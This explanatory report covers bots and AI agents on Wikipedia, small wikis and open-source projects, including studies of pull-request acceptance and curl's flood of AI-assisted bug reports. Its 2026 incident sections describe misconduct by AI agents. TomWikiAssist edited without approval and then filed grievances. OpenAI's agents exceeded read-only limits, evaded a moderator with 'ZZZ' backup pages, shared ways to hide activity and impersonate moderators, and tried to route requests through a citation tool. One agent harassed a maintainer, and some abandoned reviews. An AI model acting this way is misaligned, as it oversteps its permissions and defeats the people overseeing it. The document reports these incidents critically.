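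Wikipedia's treatment of them changed. The share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover. Each half-year's sample had about 80 good-faith newcomers, so the number who stayed fell from roughly 20 to 9, and the exact percentages deserve some caution.

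Halfaker and colleagues also modelled whether newcomers stayed, allowing for the year, the number of edits and several other factors. Their coefficients imply that a revert in the first session went with about 40% lower odds of staying. The odds were a further 88% lower if the revert was made with an automated tool, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 99%. Among 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the further reduction was about 49% and much more precisely estimated, but that group included vandals, whom Wikipedia did not want to keep.

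Newcomers whose edits were reverted were more likely to leave, but we can't conclude that the reverts caused them to leave, because reverts weren't assigned at random. Even among honest newcomers, editors probably reverted the weakest contributions most often, and the people who made them may already have been less committed. Retention also fell from year to year even when Halfaker and colleagues controlled for reverts, so something else was driving people away as well.

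A rough calculation also suggests that first-session reverts were probably a minor cause of the sudden drop in retention. Between 2006 and 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session grew by about 12 percentage points. If a quarter of those additional people would otherwise have stayed, and the reverts drove all of them away, retention would have fallen by about 3 points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles, warning messages and later reverts may explain part of the difference.

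Bots also accounted for only part of the rejection. Most of the tool-based reverts of newcomers came from programs operated by people, such as Huggle, which shows the user suspected vandalism and lets them revert it with one click. ClueBot NG cannot have caused the drop, because it arrived more than three years later. Halfaker and colleagues suggest that bot developers had already learned to be careful from early controversies over how bots treated registered editors.

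The stronger complaint is that none of the major bots could discuss their reverts, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after an automated revert. Wikipedia's custom is that someone whose edit has been undone can raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did so, editors who had reverted them by hand replied within a week 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds quick buttons to the ordinary web page, replied 53% of the time on average, but Huggle users replied only 7% of the time.

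Twinkle also makes reverting faster, yet its users answered almost as often as people who didn't use it. This suggests that people can revert quickly and still reply, though the two tools may attract different sorts of people. An operator who wants a bot to reject newcomers' edits could reasonably be expected to make sure somebody answers the newcomers' questions.

### Millions of articles and few people to maintain them

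Sverker Johansson had edited Wikipedia by hand for four years before he started using bots in 2011. His bot, Lsjbot, wrote mostly about living organisms and geographical features such as rivers. In June 2013 it created the millionth article in the Swedish edition, almost half of which it had written by then. By 2014 it was producing about 10,000 articles a day, and its total reached 9.5 million in January 2019. About two-thirds were in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines that Johansson's wife speaks natively.

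The bot gave Cebuano readers articles on a great many species and places that volunteers would probably never have written about. Johansson also defended it as a corrective to human editors, whom he described as mainly "young, white, male nerds" writing about male interests. He is partly right, since a program working through a database doesn't choose topics based on personal interest. But it reproduces any gaps and errors in the database, and critics complained that the short articles lacked meaningful content.

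It is much less clear who could maintain these articles. By February 2020 Lsjbot had made over 24 million of the Cebuano edition's 29.5 million edits, and none of the ten most active editors there was human. If a database had the wrong locations for thousands of lakes, people could not realistically correct the articles one by one. They would need someone willing to take responsibility for another bot run.

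The communities judged the project differently over time. Lsjbot stopped creating articles on the Swedish edition because, in Johansson's words, "opinions shifted" there. It also stopped on the edition in Waray, another Philippine language, where editors could not agree about automatic article creation. During 2020 it did only maintenance on the Cebuano edition. The Vietnamese edition still allows bots to create articles. These decisions show what editors wanted, but there seems to be no comparable evidence on how much readers used the articles.

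Volapük, a language that a German priest invented in the nineteenth century, is a more extreme case. It has perhaps 200 speakers, on an optimistic estimate. In 2007 Sérgio Meira used a bot to copy data into translated templates, mostly for short articles about towns in France, Italy and the United States. The Volapük edition grew from about 5,000 articles in June to over 110,000 in November. Meira hoped that "something a little crazy" would attract people to learn the language and contribute.

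In September 2007 a critic proposed closing the edition, and after a long dispute Wikipedians decided to keep it. A second proposal, to delete all the articles made by bots, failed in January 2008. Meira responded to the argument about quantity and quality by creating a new ranking of language editions. It compared the length of their articles on a fixed list of important subjects, so an edition could not rise in the ranking by adding thousands of articles about towns.

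Few of the hoped-for contributors came. The edition has 47 active contributors today, and even that many would each have had more than 2,300 articles to look after at the 2007 peak. By 2022 editors had deleted most of the bot-made articles. Meira had taken the idea from the English edition's bot-made articles on American towns, but that edition had thousands of editors to correct and extend them.

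## What happened when AI agents edited wikis without approval?

In 2026 AI agents edited several wikis without approval, and the people who maintained those wikis often had to find out for themselves who was responsible. Critics of the bot-made Volapük articles, by contrast, had known whose bot made them. In March an agent called TomWikiAssist wrote articles for the English Wikipedia. Between May and July OpenAI's agents turned a nearly abandoned German wiki into a message board. In October the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its sites too.

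The edits seem to have done little lasting damage to anything readers see. They mainly took up other people's time, and neither operator had asked those people beforehand.

### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. According to The Wikipedian, the agent began editing in the first week of March, and its subjects were AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the far future, and one on scalable oversight, which is research into how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The Long Bets article could pass a casual review but not an expert one, according to The Wikipedian.

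Volunteers check every new article on the English edition, and on 6 March they recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated. ForkLog reports that an editor called SecretSpectre noticed the account first, and that the agent admitted it was an AI as soon as SecretSpectre contacted it. The agent also put a notice on its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. The notice was honest about the automation, but an agent's promise to take responsibility means little unless editors can reach a person who can switch the agent off.

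Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the TomWikiAssist account for running an unapproved bot. In a 12 March blog post, *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) accepted the block as fair because it had not applied for approval.

The agent's blog is less reliable on other points. The agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected, but The Wikipedian's dates allow for a few days at most. It also said it edited "at scale", while The Wikipedian found that it had kept to a human pace and volume.

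Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked on the account's talk page what the agent was for. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages, and the agent replied at length and named its supposed operator. It said it had picked the articles itself, and that the operator had set only a general direction and had not reviewed the edits before they appeared.

Editors also tried to silence the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. The agent went quiet after the first attempt but not after the second. The Wikipedian reports that one editor found evidence in the public history of the agent's code that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. That would explain why the second attempt failed, although the agent may have gone quiet the first time for another reason.

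After the second attempt, the agent used its talk page to accuse an editor of misconduct. It argued that the editor had called it a slur ("clanker"), that the string was harassment, and that questions about its operator's identity were an attack on a private person. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked someone uninvolved to file one. An administrator then revoked its talk page access. The agent wrote about the affair on its blog, without mentioning the complaint, and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

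The agent's operator may have prompted the posts, although they read like a spontaneous protest. Bryan Jacobs, the operator and chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026).

Wikipedia's public pages document the edits, the disclosure, the block and the complaint. It is far less certain how much the agent decided for itself. The claim that it chose its own articles comes from the agent, and a language model's explanation of its choices is weak evidence of how it made them.

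Jacobs also said that Wikipedia was missing important material and that the block was an overreaction. He has a point, since editors barely mentioned the edits themselves, according to the agent. But the bot policy requires approval no matter how good a bot's edits are. If the agent's account is right, Jacobs had not read the articles before they went live, so the first people to check them were volunteers who had never agreed to do it.

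Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent. Another replied that this made no difference to how they should proceed. That reply seems right about the block, because Wikipedia's rule on bot-like editing also covers edits made by hand.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and edited through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account went quiet and an administrator blocked it. Because it never explained itself, editors learned much less about it than about TomWikiAssist.

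### The rule of 20 March

On 20 March, two weeks after volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist, the English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-written text. News reports have tended to conflate the two events. Gizmodo considers whether the agent's edits fit the new rule's exceptions before mentioning that the agent was blocked before the rule changed. The headline of 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* also fits the new rule better than the block, which stopped the account from editing articles at all.

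A narrower guideline, which editors adopted on 24 November 2025, also applied while the agent was editing. Under this guideline, nobody should use a language model to generate a new article "from scratch" (Willison, 2025). TomWikiAssist's new articles went against it too, but it did not cover additions to existing articles.

Wikipedia's March rule, printed in its volunteer-written newspaper The Signpost (2026), prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, provided that the model adds no content of its own. The rule advises caution with these copyedits because a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Editors may also use a model to translate articles from another language edition if they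 follow separate guidance on translation.

According to an explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about language models had multiplied and "editors were being overwhelmed". Lebleu opened the final discussion to present a proposal by another editor, Kowal2701.

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that the vote was 40 to 2, citing 404 Media. Adair refers to a discussion among more than 40 editors, which would be consistent with 42 votes. The Signpost gives no count but describes the consensus as overwhelming. The exact count matters little because Wikipedians decide by consensus.

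Editors of the German edition had been more divided. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that they adopted a ban in February by 208 votes to 108. The ban applies to discussion pages as well as articles, so both TomWikiAssist's articles and its complaint would have broken it there.

Agents still need bot approval under the March rule, which covers where the words come from. The bot policy covers whether a person decides on each edit. Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks the March rule without running a bot, while an agent that only repairs dead links needs approval but might not break the March rule. TomWikiAssist's articles would now break both rules.

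### DseWiki

DseWiki is a roughly 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the research group Nightingale reported that AI agents had been using DseWiki as a message board. They had started looking for agents on the public internet after OpenAI's agents broke into systems in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

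The researchers believe the agents' task involved looking things up online. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes their finding that the agents were supposed to have read but not write access to the internet. On DseWiki, the agents asked each other for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. Their messages suggest that the task had a time limit, which would explain why ready-made answers were useful.

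Agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up, but that activity then surged to about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

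The published totals vary because they count different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* says the researchers found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, including roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki. Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits.

The posts on DseWiki carried 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. That comes to fewer than five edits per name. We can't infer the number of agents from the number of names, because the agents chose the names and one agent could have used several.

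During the busiest week, DseWiki received about 1,860 edits a day, or one every 46 seconds. Many of these probably changed existing pages, but if only one in five created a new page, the wiki would still have gained about 370 pages a day. A moderator who took 30 seconds to open, judge and delete each one would have needed about three hours a day. With only one hour a day, the moderator could have deleted 120 pages, and the backlog would have grown by about 250 pages a day.

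Agents also began to respond to deletions by creating new pages. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page disappeared.

The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that OpenAI disputed that any of this was hacking. DseWiki accepted edits from the public, but people who open a wiki to strangers are inviting contributions to its subject. Even if the agents misunderstood that invitation when they first posted, the deletions showed that somebody objected. At least some of the agents recognised what the moderator was doing and worked around it.

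### How researchers linked the agents to OpenAI

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The names alone prove little, since anyone can choose one. The researchers also traced 98.5% of the suspected edits to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. More specific evidence came from the wiki's visitors, which included the service ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages, as well as internet addresses associated with OpenAI.

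These clues made a strong circumstantial case, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. It is less clear why the edits stopped. They ended abruptly after the visits from OpenAI's addresses, so the researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. This is plausible, but the agents' task might also have finished at about that time. The burst in July shows that whatever happened on 22 June did not keep every agent off the wiki.

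OpenAI first said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed. It later called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. It did not say when it learned of the edits. Reuters cited two unnamed people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied a claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

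The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, so the date could matter if this incident counts as serious.

Besides DseWiki, agents edited a high school teacher's small chemistry wiki nearly 30 times from May to July to pass each other useful links, according to Fortune (2026). Von Arx's group soon had credible reports of agent activity on 23 further sites, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Von Arx cautioned that nobody knew how much more activity there was.

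### The edits on Wikimedia's own sites

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own records. On 5 October 2026 it published its findings in a statement, much of which Greig quotes. The statement describes heavy traffic, a set of unapproved edits and some attempts to misuse a note-taking tool.

*OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the edits were mostly tests in sandboxes, where ordinary readers do not see them. The Foundation considered a few other edits "potentially malicious" because they tried to make a citation tool fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to fetch data through Etherpad, a shared notepad that the Foundation hosts for its volunteers. Other agents wrote notes there about their tasks, but the Foundation found no sign that this led to coordination.

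"Potentially" is a fair qualification, because an agent that can't reach a website directly might use a citation tool to reach it, simply to finish its task. That would use the Foundation's servers for a purpose nobody there had agreed to, even though it wouldn't be an attack on Wikipedia's articles. The other website would also receive the request from Wikimedia instead of OpenAI.

The evidence is also more one-sided than for DseWiki. The Foundation attributed the edits to OpenAI with some confidence but said only that the notes on Etherpad were "likely" written by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

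### What the agents had in common

| | TomWikiAssist | DseWiki | Wikimedia's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent purpose | To add articles that the operator thought were missing | To share answers and ways around restrictions | Mostly tests, with a few attempts to fetch outside data |
| Disclosure | After an editor asked | Many names mentioned OpenAI, but nobody told the moderator | None of the kind that Wikipedia requires |
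| Number of agents | One | Unknown, under about 3,700 names | Unknown |
| Who did the extra work | Volunteer editors | A moderator | Foundation staff |

TomWikiAssist is the only one of these agents that appears to have been trying to improve a wiki. For OpenAI's agents, a wiki was a convenient place to leave a message or a possible route to something else. Jacobs might have prevented TomWikiAssist's unapproved edits by applying for approval, and editors could have explained what they wanted from new articles. OpenAI had no contribution to propose, so it needed to keep its agents from editing at all.

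The agents also disclosed too much or too little. TomWikiAssist was open about being an agent once somebody asked, but then revealed too much by naming a person whose identity editors couldn't confirm. On DseWiki, an account called OpenAIResearcher revealed something about its origin but gave the moderator nobody to contact. Other posts shared ways to hide the agents' activity and impersonate the moderators.

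The ordinary approval requirement applied to all of TomWikiAssist's work. DseWiki is a separate site that isn't bound by Wikipedia's rules, but the same conduct on Wikipedia would have broken nearly every condition in its bot policy. Nobody had agreed to the task, it was of no use to the encyclopedia, and the accounts did not identify an operator who would answer questions.

The policy lets operators make a very small number of test edits in a sandbox without approval, so the sandbox edits might have been acceptable if an agent had made only a few and its operator had identified it. That exemption would not cover using a citation tool to reach other websites.

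A limit on each account's edits would probably have caught little of this. TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace, and the names on DseWiki averaged fewer than five edits each over six weeks. Some names may have been far busier than others, but a cap loose enough for an enthusiastic human editor would have let most of them through. Only a limit on the combined activity of one operator's agents would have caught the surge, and the moderator couldn't reliably tell which accounts had the same operator.

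### Why small wikis are worse placed

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia noticed TomWikiAssist within days because they routinely check new articles. The site had 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low according to The Signpost, but any of them could block an account. On DseWiki, the first clean-up came nine days after the first successful edit. That was quick for a site that had averaged two edits a year, and it depended on someone still checking the site.

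The size of a Wikipedia edition matters too. The Serbian edition has over 704,000 articles and ten active administrators. An agent that edited there at DseWiki's peak rate would make about 186 edits a day per administrator.

The Foundation could also assign a security team to reconstruct what had happened. Even so, the Foundation began investigating only after outsiders had found agents on other sites, and it was concerned about how much effort the search took. It pointed out that many smaller organisations lack the resources for such an investigation. The owner of a small wiki may have nobody to read the server records, and may not know that an odd series of edits is part of something larger.

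The agents' edits to a dormant wiki interrupted very few contributors, but they made its old pages harder to use by adding thousands of unrelated ones. Those old pages may be the only record of the community's discussions. Locking the site would protect them but also shut out human strangers.

Whoever runs the agents is much better placed to notice and stop the problem, and can at least tell the people affected. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, provides hosting and software for DseWiki and five other wikis that the agents edited. Reuters asked OpenAI whether it was contacting the owners of affected sites and got no direct answer. Leitner said the company had not been in touch.

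## What do AI agents cost open-source projects, and what rules have projects made?

DseWiki's moderator could delete the agents' pages only after they appeared. Open-source maintainers can refuse a change before it enters the project, which protects users, but someone still has to read every proposed change.

Projects accept most pull requests from AI agents, and the accepted work seems about as sound as people's. The main burden is the time maintainers spend checking contributions. Better AI has not clearly reduced that time, because the number of contributions has also risen. About one in seven popular projects with a written AI policy bans AI-written code. Most allow it, usually on the condition that a person understands the work.

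### What a reviewer has to check

A contributor who can't change a repository directly makes a personal copy, changes the copy and opens a pull request to bring the change into the original. Automated checks usually build the program and run its tests. A maintainer then reads the changed lines and may ask for corrections. Finally, the maintainer either closes the request or merges it, which makes the change part of the project.

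Maintainers evaluate a pull request's correctness, maintainability, risk and fit with the project, according to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026). Automated tests help mostly with correctness, and only where someone has written a test for the behaviour in question. If an agent adds a new option to a program and it works perfectly, the maintainers still have to decide whether they want to support it for years.

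An agent can take part in this process much as a person does. In an example from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), GitHub's Copilot agent took on a reported problem, wrote a patch, opened a pull request and answered a reviewer's comment with a correction. When an agent submits a patch that nobody requested, reviewers have to do the same checks and also decide whether anybody wanted it.

Automated pull requests annoyed maintainers before language models could write them. Bots such as Dependabot watch the outside software that a project relies on and propose an update when a new version appears. Even a small, correct request could interrupt a maintainer. Researchers including Wessel and colleagues studied bots in pull requests. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the earlier research, projects accepted bots' requests less often and responded to them more slowly, and maintainers grew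 tired of the noise and notifications. Projects often refused requests because of their volume, false alarms or patches that broke easily.

### How often projects accept agents' work

Many studies of agents' pull requests draw on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 requests to 116,211 repositories, collected up to 1 August 2025. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 requests to projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Codex wrote 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Averages over the subset therefore mostly reflect Codex in its first months.

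Acceptance rates differed widely between products. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average acceptance rates across task types of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. Every agent did well on documentation, and maintenance work was accepted more often than new features or bug fixes. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, followed 489 popular Python projects until November 2025. These projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests that they decided on. The rate was 90% for Codex, 69% for Copilot and 38% for Devin. Copilot's rate was much higher than in the first study, so a tool's acceptance rate depends heavily on which projects researchers study.

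These rates also mix strangers' work with insiders' work. AIDev includes 72,189 developers, fewer than the number of repositories, which suggests that many people were running agents on their own projects. When developers merge patches from their own agents, we learn little about whether they would welcome a stranger's agent.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) is the newest large study comparing agents with people in the same repositories. It covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that specify which servers, networks and permissions cloud services should set up. The researchers distinguished pull requests that openly came from an agent from those where only the commits (the saved changes) carried traces of one, such as a line crediting Claude Code.

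| Source of the change | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no trace of an agent | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – |
| Agents, with traces only in the commits | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Agents, openly identified | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Rule-based bots | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

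The last column compares requests within the same repository and adjusts for their size, their date and the software involved. On that measure, the agents in the second row do slightly worse than people. Their unadjusted merge rate is higher than people's because they mostly worked in repositories that accept more requests. Those repositories merged 86.2% of people's requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

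One possible reason for the larger deficit among openly identified agents is that maintainers are harsher on work they know came from a machine. Another is that developers check an agent's work before submitting it under their own names. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's pull requests when a developer submitted its commits, but only 70.3% when the agent opened the request. However, Claude did about equally well both ways (88.3% and 89.8%), so neither explanation seems to hold for every tool.

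The comparison counts AI-written work as a person's when it leaves no trace of AI use, which probably makes the groups look more alike than they are. This problem was hard to avoid. The data also show which tool wrote a change but not which version of its language model, and they end in May 2026.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) also controlled for the contributor. It compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same repositories. Projects merged the Claude Code requests less often, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Since the developers were the same, their reputation can't explain the difference, though they may have used the agent for different kinds of work.

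Part of the gap between agents and people arises because people with merge permission can merge their own work, while an agent usually needs someone else to accept its work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at fixes meant to make programs faster, in projects that received them from both agents and people. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the people's. Projects merged about 95% of the approved fixes from each group. Of the fixes that nobody else had approved, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's, and in most of the human cases the author did the merging.

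Maintainers are also taking longer to decide. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from around 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The share of agents' work merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12%, close to the 14% for people. Merge times rose for people too. Projects may have become more careful, or agents may have spread to projects that were already careful. These times cover only merged requests, so they don't show how long unwanted ones stay in the queue.

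Much of the review is also automated. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's requests in the same repositories. Among requests with a recorded review, people took part in reviewing 42% of agents' requests and 47% of people's. They reviewed without any AI help in only 8% of cases for agents' requests and 25% for people's. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, and maintainers who write such instructions are doing some of the operator's job.

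### Why projects refuse it

Projects can refuse an agent's pull request for reasons other than a mistake by the agent. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 refused requests to projects with at least 500 stars. They found a clear technical failure, such as a failing test, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% failed for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate, going inactive or being replaced by a newer request. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for refusal.

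Peralta and colleagues conclude that counting refusals greatly overstates how often agents make errors. That seems right, but the 35.7% of refusals attributed to technical failures is a minimum, because a maintainer can close a broken patch without saying why. If the unexplained refusals had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, technical failures would account for about 53% of all refusals.

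Unexplained refusals were even more common in infrastructure code. Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers gave no reason for 75% of the requests they refused from openly identified agents, and for 54% of those where only the commits showed traces of an agent. They also read 60 refused agent requests closely and found only four where the explanation mentioned that an agent had done the work. Closing a request silently saves the maintainer time, but it gives the operator nothing to learn from. About 70% of refused bot requests were out of date because a newer version of the same update had replaced them.

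Other studies list similar causes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes work by Ehsani and colleagues, who found that most refusals came from duplicate requests, failing builds or tests, and reviewers abandoning the request. Projects also merged larger changes less often. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which projects refused 46.41% of agents' bug fixes. The researchers identified 14 reasons for the refusals, some of which concerned whether the fix was relevant.

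Agents, like reviewers, sometimes abandon requests. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 28.3% of agents' requests almost at once. When a reviewer asked for changes instead, some agents never returned, which the study calls ghosting. It gives the rate as 3.8% in one place and 10% in another, so the safer claim is that ghosting happens in a minority of cases. It was most common with large changes to many files that the agent had submitted without a plan. Reviewers are also likely to have spent the most time on those requests.

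An agent that responds to a refusal can be worse than one that disappears. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (2026), a blog post by someone who maintains over 300 projects, mentions an agent that harassed a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib for not merging its code.

### What projects get in return

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This result is partly due to reviewers, since the comparison covers only changes they accepted.

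Barrak and colleagues' comparison also included refused requests. They paired 2,645 agent requests with human requests from the same repository and period, and looked for signs of wasteful configuration, such as keeping logs for too long. These appeared in 10.4% of the agent requests and 10.3% of the human ones. The similar rates are reassuring about wasteful configuration, but the comparison does not cover security holes or code that solves the wrong problem.

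*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced faults detected by automated code checkers were still present in the latest version of the code. Without the same figure for faults introduced by people, we can't tell whether that is unusual.

Most merged requests also needed little visible help. Peralta and colleagues read 364 of them and found that reviewers had asked for changes or made corrections in 15.4%. These usually concerned missing tests or the project's conventions rather than the code's main function. The 15.4% figure may understate reviewers' work, because reading a change and finding nothing wrong leaves hardly any trace.

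Bigger changes also take longer to read. In the infrastructure study, the typical agent request changed about 250 to 300 lines, while the typical request from a person changed 71. Agents sent fewer than 100 such requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. Even if each line is as good as a person's, reviewers have many more lines to check.

### curl's bug reports

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers estimate that the library runs in about thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws, with help from HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. Bug reports are not pull requests, but they compete for the same maintainers' attention. A plausible false report can take a long time to dismiss, because somebody has to establish that the supposed attack doesn't work.

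By January 2026 curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had decided to end the project's bug bounty payments. curl had received seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* reports that the share of useful submissions had fallen from 15% to 5%.

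LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports from a talk that Stenberg had already tried gentler measures. First, curl added a required question about AI use to its submission form. The first three or four reporters answered honestly, but later ones did not admit using it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The bug bounty officially ended on 31 January, as announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

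Stenberg complained about bad AI-assisted reports, but *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he also knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections.

In March curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April post on Stenberg's blog, says that worthless reports are no longer a problem but the volume of reports is. About 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly above the level before AI. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate in earlier years.

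This did not lighten the maintainers' work. Suppose curl used to receive 100 reports in some period and 5% were real, which left five flaws to fix. If 200 reports arrive and 15% are real, the maintainers have twice as many reports to read and 30 flaws to fix.

Ending the payments may have driven away some people who were only after money, but it probably wasn't the main reason the reports improved, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are the likelier cause. At least in security research, AI's progress within two months contradicted the February blog post about AI destroying open source, which had argued that code generation was no longer improving as it had.

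The better reports kept coming. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. The maintainers then refused vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, describes almost immediate relief and says the team could finally review pull requests for features it wanted. By the end of July, nobody had needed an emergency fix and no paying customers had complained. Still, a month is short, and Stenberg acknowledges it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything.

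Users benefit from the reports too. The release planned for 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023. Stenberg later wrote that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports from the preceding few months, so it probably helped find the high-rated flaw. *curl on OSS-Scanner* rejects the advice to ignore AI-assisted reports, because ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users exposed.

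Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, so he limits the practice to less serious flaws.

curl also volunteered for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to scan open-source projects for security problems. On 5 November it sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not even bugs, and one would have had the project replace safe code with vulnerable code. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but many concerned situations that no user had ever run into. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting when Stenberg wrote about them, and Stenberg was considering whether curl should stay in the program if the findings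 remained so minor.

Stenberg submitted the 45 reports to the team over several days to soften the impact. An agent or its operator could space out reports in the same way when sending them.

### What popular projects' policies allow

Maintainers have begun to write down what they expect from people who use AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub for such policies. They looked in dedicated policy files, contributor guides and instruction files for AI agents, and found policies in 245 projects, or about 12%. Some of the others may publish their rules elsewhere, such as on their websites. The researchers then added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, which brought the total to 281. The percentages that follow are shares of these policies and may not hold for small projects.

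Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, which can mean a person must understand, review or test the work. The survey doesn't count these duties separately, so we don't know how many projects require testing. PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product, asks for several of them: "Understand your code, test it, and be ready to explain."

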